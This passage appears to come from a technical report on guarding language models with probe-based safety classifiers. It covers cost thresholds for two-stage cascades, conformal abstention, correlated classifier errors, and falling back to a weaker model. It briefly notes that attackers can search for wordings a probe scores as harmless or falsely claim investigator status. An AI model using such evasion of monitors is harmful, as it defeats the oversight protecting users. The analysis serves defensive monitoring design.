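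Let $p$ be the probability, implied by the probe's score, that a request is harmful. As before, $M$ is the loss from answering a harmful request and $R$ is the loss from refusing a harmless one. A check adds a loss $K$ in money and delay. It misses a share $m_2$ of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly refuses a share $r_2$ of the harmless ones.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer | $pM$ |
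| Refuse | $(1-p)R$ |
| Check and follow the result | $K + p\,m_2M + (1-p)\,r_2R$ |

Checking is the cheapest of the three when

$$\frac{K + r_2R}{(1-m_2)M + r_2R} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{(1-r_2)R - K}{(1-r_2)R + m_2M}$$

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, and the second classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Without the second check, the gate would refuse any request with more than a 0.99% probability of being harmful. Adding the check replaces that single threshold with the two shown in the table.

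| Price of a check, in wrongful refusals | Answer below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 8.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.61% | 4.1% |
| 0.84 | 0.99% | 1.0% |

If the penalty for running a second check is more than about 0.84 times the penalty for a wrongful refusal, the gate has no middle zone of requests to send for checking. Even a perfect check can't reduce the expected penalty by more than that of one wrongful refusal, because the gate could refuse the request without checking it.

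Even a second check that took no extra time or compute would be useless when the probability of harm is far below or above the threshold for refusing. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso, says a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. If a request has a 0.03% probability of harm, a flag from the second classifier raises it only to about 0.5%, so the gate should still let the model answer. If the probability is 20%, a favourable result lowers it only to about 2.6%, and the gate should still refuse.

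The next table applies this to the running example of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Both cascades refuse a request outright if it scores above the threshold where the probe catches 60% of harmful requests. Below that, the narrow cascade sends requests to the second check down to the 90% threshold, and the wide one down to the 95% threshold. The last two columns give the total loss, measured in wrongful refusals.

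| Rule | Requests checked | Harmful answered | Wrongful refusals | Cost with checks at 0.01 | Cost with checks at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 90% | 0 | 100 | 9,990 | 19,990 | 19,990 |
| Narrow cascade | 9,291 | 130 | 1,449 | 14,541 | **15,378** |
| Wide cascade | 49,301 | 85 | 3,447 | **12,440** | 16,877 |

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates a break-even value for a check by dividing the loss avoided through fewer errors by the share of cases sent to review. By this measure, the wide cascade beats the single threshold as long as a check counts as less than 0.16 of a wrongful refusal. But the narrow cascade beats the wide one whenever a check counts as more than 0.06. An operator should therefore ask whether each widening of the zone prevents enough errors to justify the added checks,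 and not only whether the whole cascade does.

If the operator counts a wrongful refusal as a one-dollar loss, a language model that costs a tenth of a cent per check is worth using on every request in the wide zone, but a human reviewer who costs a dollar per case isn't worth using on any request, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### Conformal sets that contain both labels

Class-wise conformal thresholds can also define the middle zone. A request's conformal set includes "harmless" unless its score is too high for a harmless request, and "harmful" unless its score is too low for a harmful one. Singh and colleagues let the system decide when the set contains exactly one label and send all other cases to a person.

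In the running example, no single threshold can limit both over-refusal to 1% and misses to 5%. Under both limits, the sets contain both labels for the 50 harmful and 39,960 harmless requests that score between the two thresholds. Sending these 40,010 requests to a second classifier keeps the gate's automatic decisions within both limits. The limits do not cover the whole system, because the second classifier adds its own errors.

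If the probe separates the classes well enough, the two thresholds swap places. Requests that score between them then get empty prediction sets, because their scores are unusually high for harmless requests and unusually low for harmful ones. Singh and colleagues also send these requests to review, because they may be a kind of input that the calibration data lacked.

Singh and colleagues tested their method on 15 tabular datasets, including credit and medical records, and found that it lowered costs under realistic review budgets. But a conformal zone is based on error limits and does not account for the burden of a check. In the running example, checking the 40,010 requests is worthwhile only if each check is less than 6% as bad as a wrongful refusal.

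### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with prompted Gemini models. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%), and it cost about one fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case.

To find the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then reassign requests to the probe from either end of its ranking, at each step choosing the end where doing so adds the least error. Sometimes the error falls because the probe is right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can make fewer errors than the language model alone. Beyond the best point, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse.

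The evidence for lower error is weak, however. The error bars overlap in most settings, and the researchers used test results to choose the best share of requests to send to the second check, which slightly favours the cascade. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

The cost figures are also not quite consistent. If every call cost the same, sending 8% of calls to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. An appendix gives the share as 3%, which would still cost more than one fiftieth as much. Prompt length might explain the difference, since a few prompts of nearly a million tokens could account for much of the total cost, and the probe may have handled most of those without Flash. The saving is large on any of these figures, and it is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

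Flash gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of most of Pro's reasoning.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a similar cascade, but to detect interactions where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic examples from GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets.

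With false positives limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest that a probe could serve as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes cases.

One cascade ranks all cases by probe score, sends a chosen percentage around the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. For most of the language models, this gave a higher AUROC than the probe or the language model alone. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the cascade had to send only 40% of the cases to match the language model's performance on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters also improved the results, even though that model did worse than the probe by itself.

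There were two exceptions. Prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model, did about as well alone as in the cascade, so the cascade only saved money. Using a prompted model with 1 billion parameters as the second check gave much worse results than the probe alone, since averaging a good score with a bad one can make it less accurate.

Choosing cases around the median works in this test because half the examples are high-stakes, so the median falls roughly where the two groups meet. In a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the median request is plainly harmless, and checking it would waste money. McKenzie and colleagues advise against this selection rule in a deployed system, where a high-stakes label would only be the start of further processing.

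A cascade can also be slightly less accurate than its second stage. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model with a fast classifier that scores a request in 8 milliseconds and a slower one that generates a short verdict. On 2,000 harmful requests, the slow classifier alone caught 96.6%. A cascade that used the slow classifier only when the fast one gave a score from 0.3 to 0.7 caught 94.4%, with a similar false positive rate, and generated a verdict for only a third of the requests.

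### Shared errors and lost requests

A second check helps only if it can tell apart requests that the probe cannot. If both react to the same alarming words, the second check will mostly repeat the probe's mistakes.

Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless requests, the second classifier also flags 5% when tested on ordinary traffic, and the system refuses only requests that both flag. If their errors are independent, the system refuses 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of harmless requests. But if the second classifier flags half of the harmless requests that the probe has flagged, the system refuses 2.5%, ten times as many. The operator therefore has to measure the second classifier's error rates on requests from the middle zone. Böttcher and Felder assume independence in their formulas for combined tests but note that real test results may be correlated.

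The second check is less likely to repeat the first one's errors if it uses a different kind of classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that the probe and Flash fail on different kinds of prompts. In the second stage of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe's score with a separate classifier's because the two signals complement each other. Another probe on the same activations would probably add less.

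Even if the two classifiers' errors are independent, the cascade misses any harmful request that scores below the lower threshold, because it never sends that request to the second classifier. These requests account for 50 of the 85 misses in the wide cascade above, and even a perfect second check would not catch them. When both classifiers must flag a request, their detection rates multiply if their errors are independent. A probe that catches 95% of harmful requests and a second classifier that catches 90% together catch only 85.5%. The upper threshold avoids some of this loss because the cascade refuses the highest-scoring requests without running the second classifier.

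The lower threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly every attack, even if it causes many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. An attacker can still look for wordings that the probe scores as harmless, and a better second classifier does not prevent this.

### What can happen after a flag

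Some requests remain uncertain after any number of checks because the text lacks the fact that would settle whether they are harmful. For example, *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) notes that similar language can describe deploying malware or analysing it during an authorised investigation. The study tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. For the Llama model, a threshold chosen on other data to catch about 95% of harmful requests blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in these pairs.

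A clarifying question works well when a fact is missing and the user has no reason to lie, as when a maths problem omits a quantity. But an attacker can falsely claim to be an investigator, so for dangerous requests the system needs an answer it can verify. Anthropic's trusted access programmes vet users in advance and give selected security organisations and biology researchers a version of the model with some safeguards removed.

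The model can also give a partial or safer answer, such as explaining how to fix a software flaw without writing code that exploits it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier puts a risk label and a short explanation before the user's request, and the model then answers the expanded prompt. The model can disregard the warning, so a false alarm does little harm, but the system therefore depends on the model's judgement, which an attacker may already have defeated. A probe's score is available only after the model has read the prompt, so putting a warning in front means processing the prompt again. Putting the warning at the end would avoid most of this reprocessing.

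Human review suits email better than live conversation because an email can wait. Bista and colleagues use each email's conformal p-value to choose one of four responses. Emails above 0.10 go through, those from 0.01 to 0.10 go to an analyst, those from 0.005 to 0.01 go to a specialist, and the system blocks the rest, though staff can reverse a block. If the calibration emails are exchangeable with new ones, at most 10% of legitimate emails face any intervention and at most 0.5% get blocked. A chatbot operator would need many reviewers to do the same. At two minutes per request, reading the 49,301 requests in the wide cascade would take more than 1,600 hours.

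### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers). When the classifiers detect such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release, Fable 5 can also be set to refuse these requests.

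Anthropic calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and says it tuned the classifiers to be cautious. For biology and chemistry, most requests initially went to the weaker model. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but this is not an over-refusal rate, since a session may contain many requests and some of the flagged ones were harmful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer as testing continued. The classifiers are separate AI systems, so the launch is not evidence about how well probes work, but the reasoning for preferring a fallback to a refusal applies to any gate.

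Suppose a milder response costs a harmless user a fraction $a$ of what a refusal would cost and prevents a fraction $e$ of the harm from a harmful request. It is better than a normal answer when $p\,e\,M > (1-p)\,a\,R$, or

$$p > \frac{aR}{aR + eM}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, the threshold for refusing is a 0.99% probability that the request is harmful. If falling back to a weaker model is a tenth as bad as refusing a harmless request, and prevents half the harm from a harmful one, the threshold for intervening falls to 0.20%. For the running example's probe, trained on balanced data, the score needed to intervene falls from 0.909 to 0.67. Refusal is still the best response above a probability of about 1.8%, because the harm the weaker model could do then outweighs the benefit of giving harmless users some answer.

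Both fractions vary between users and requests. Someone who asks an occasional chemistry question loses little when a weaker model answers it, but a chemist loses most of the main model's benefit if nearly all their questions go to the weaker one. A weaker model may be much worse at finding unknown software flaws but still write a convincing phishing email. If $e$ is smaller than $a$, the fallback is never the best choice, and the gate should either send the request to the main model or refuse it.
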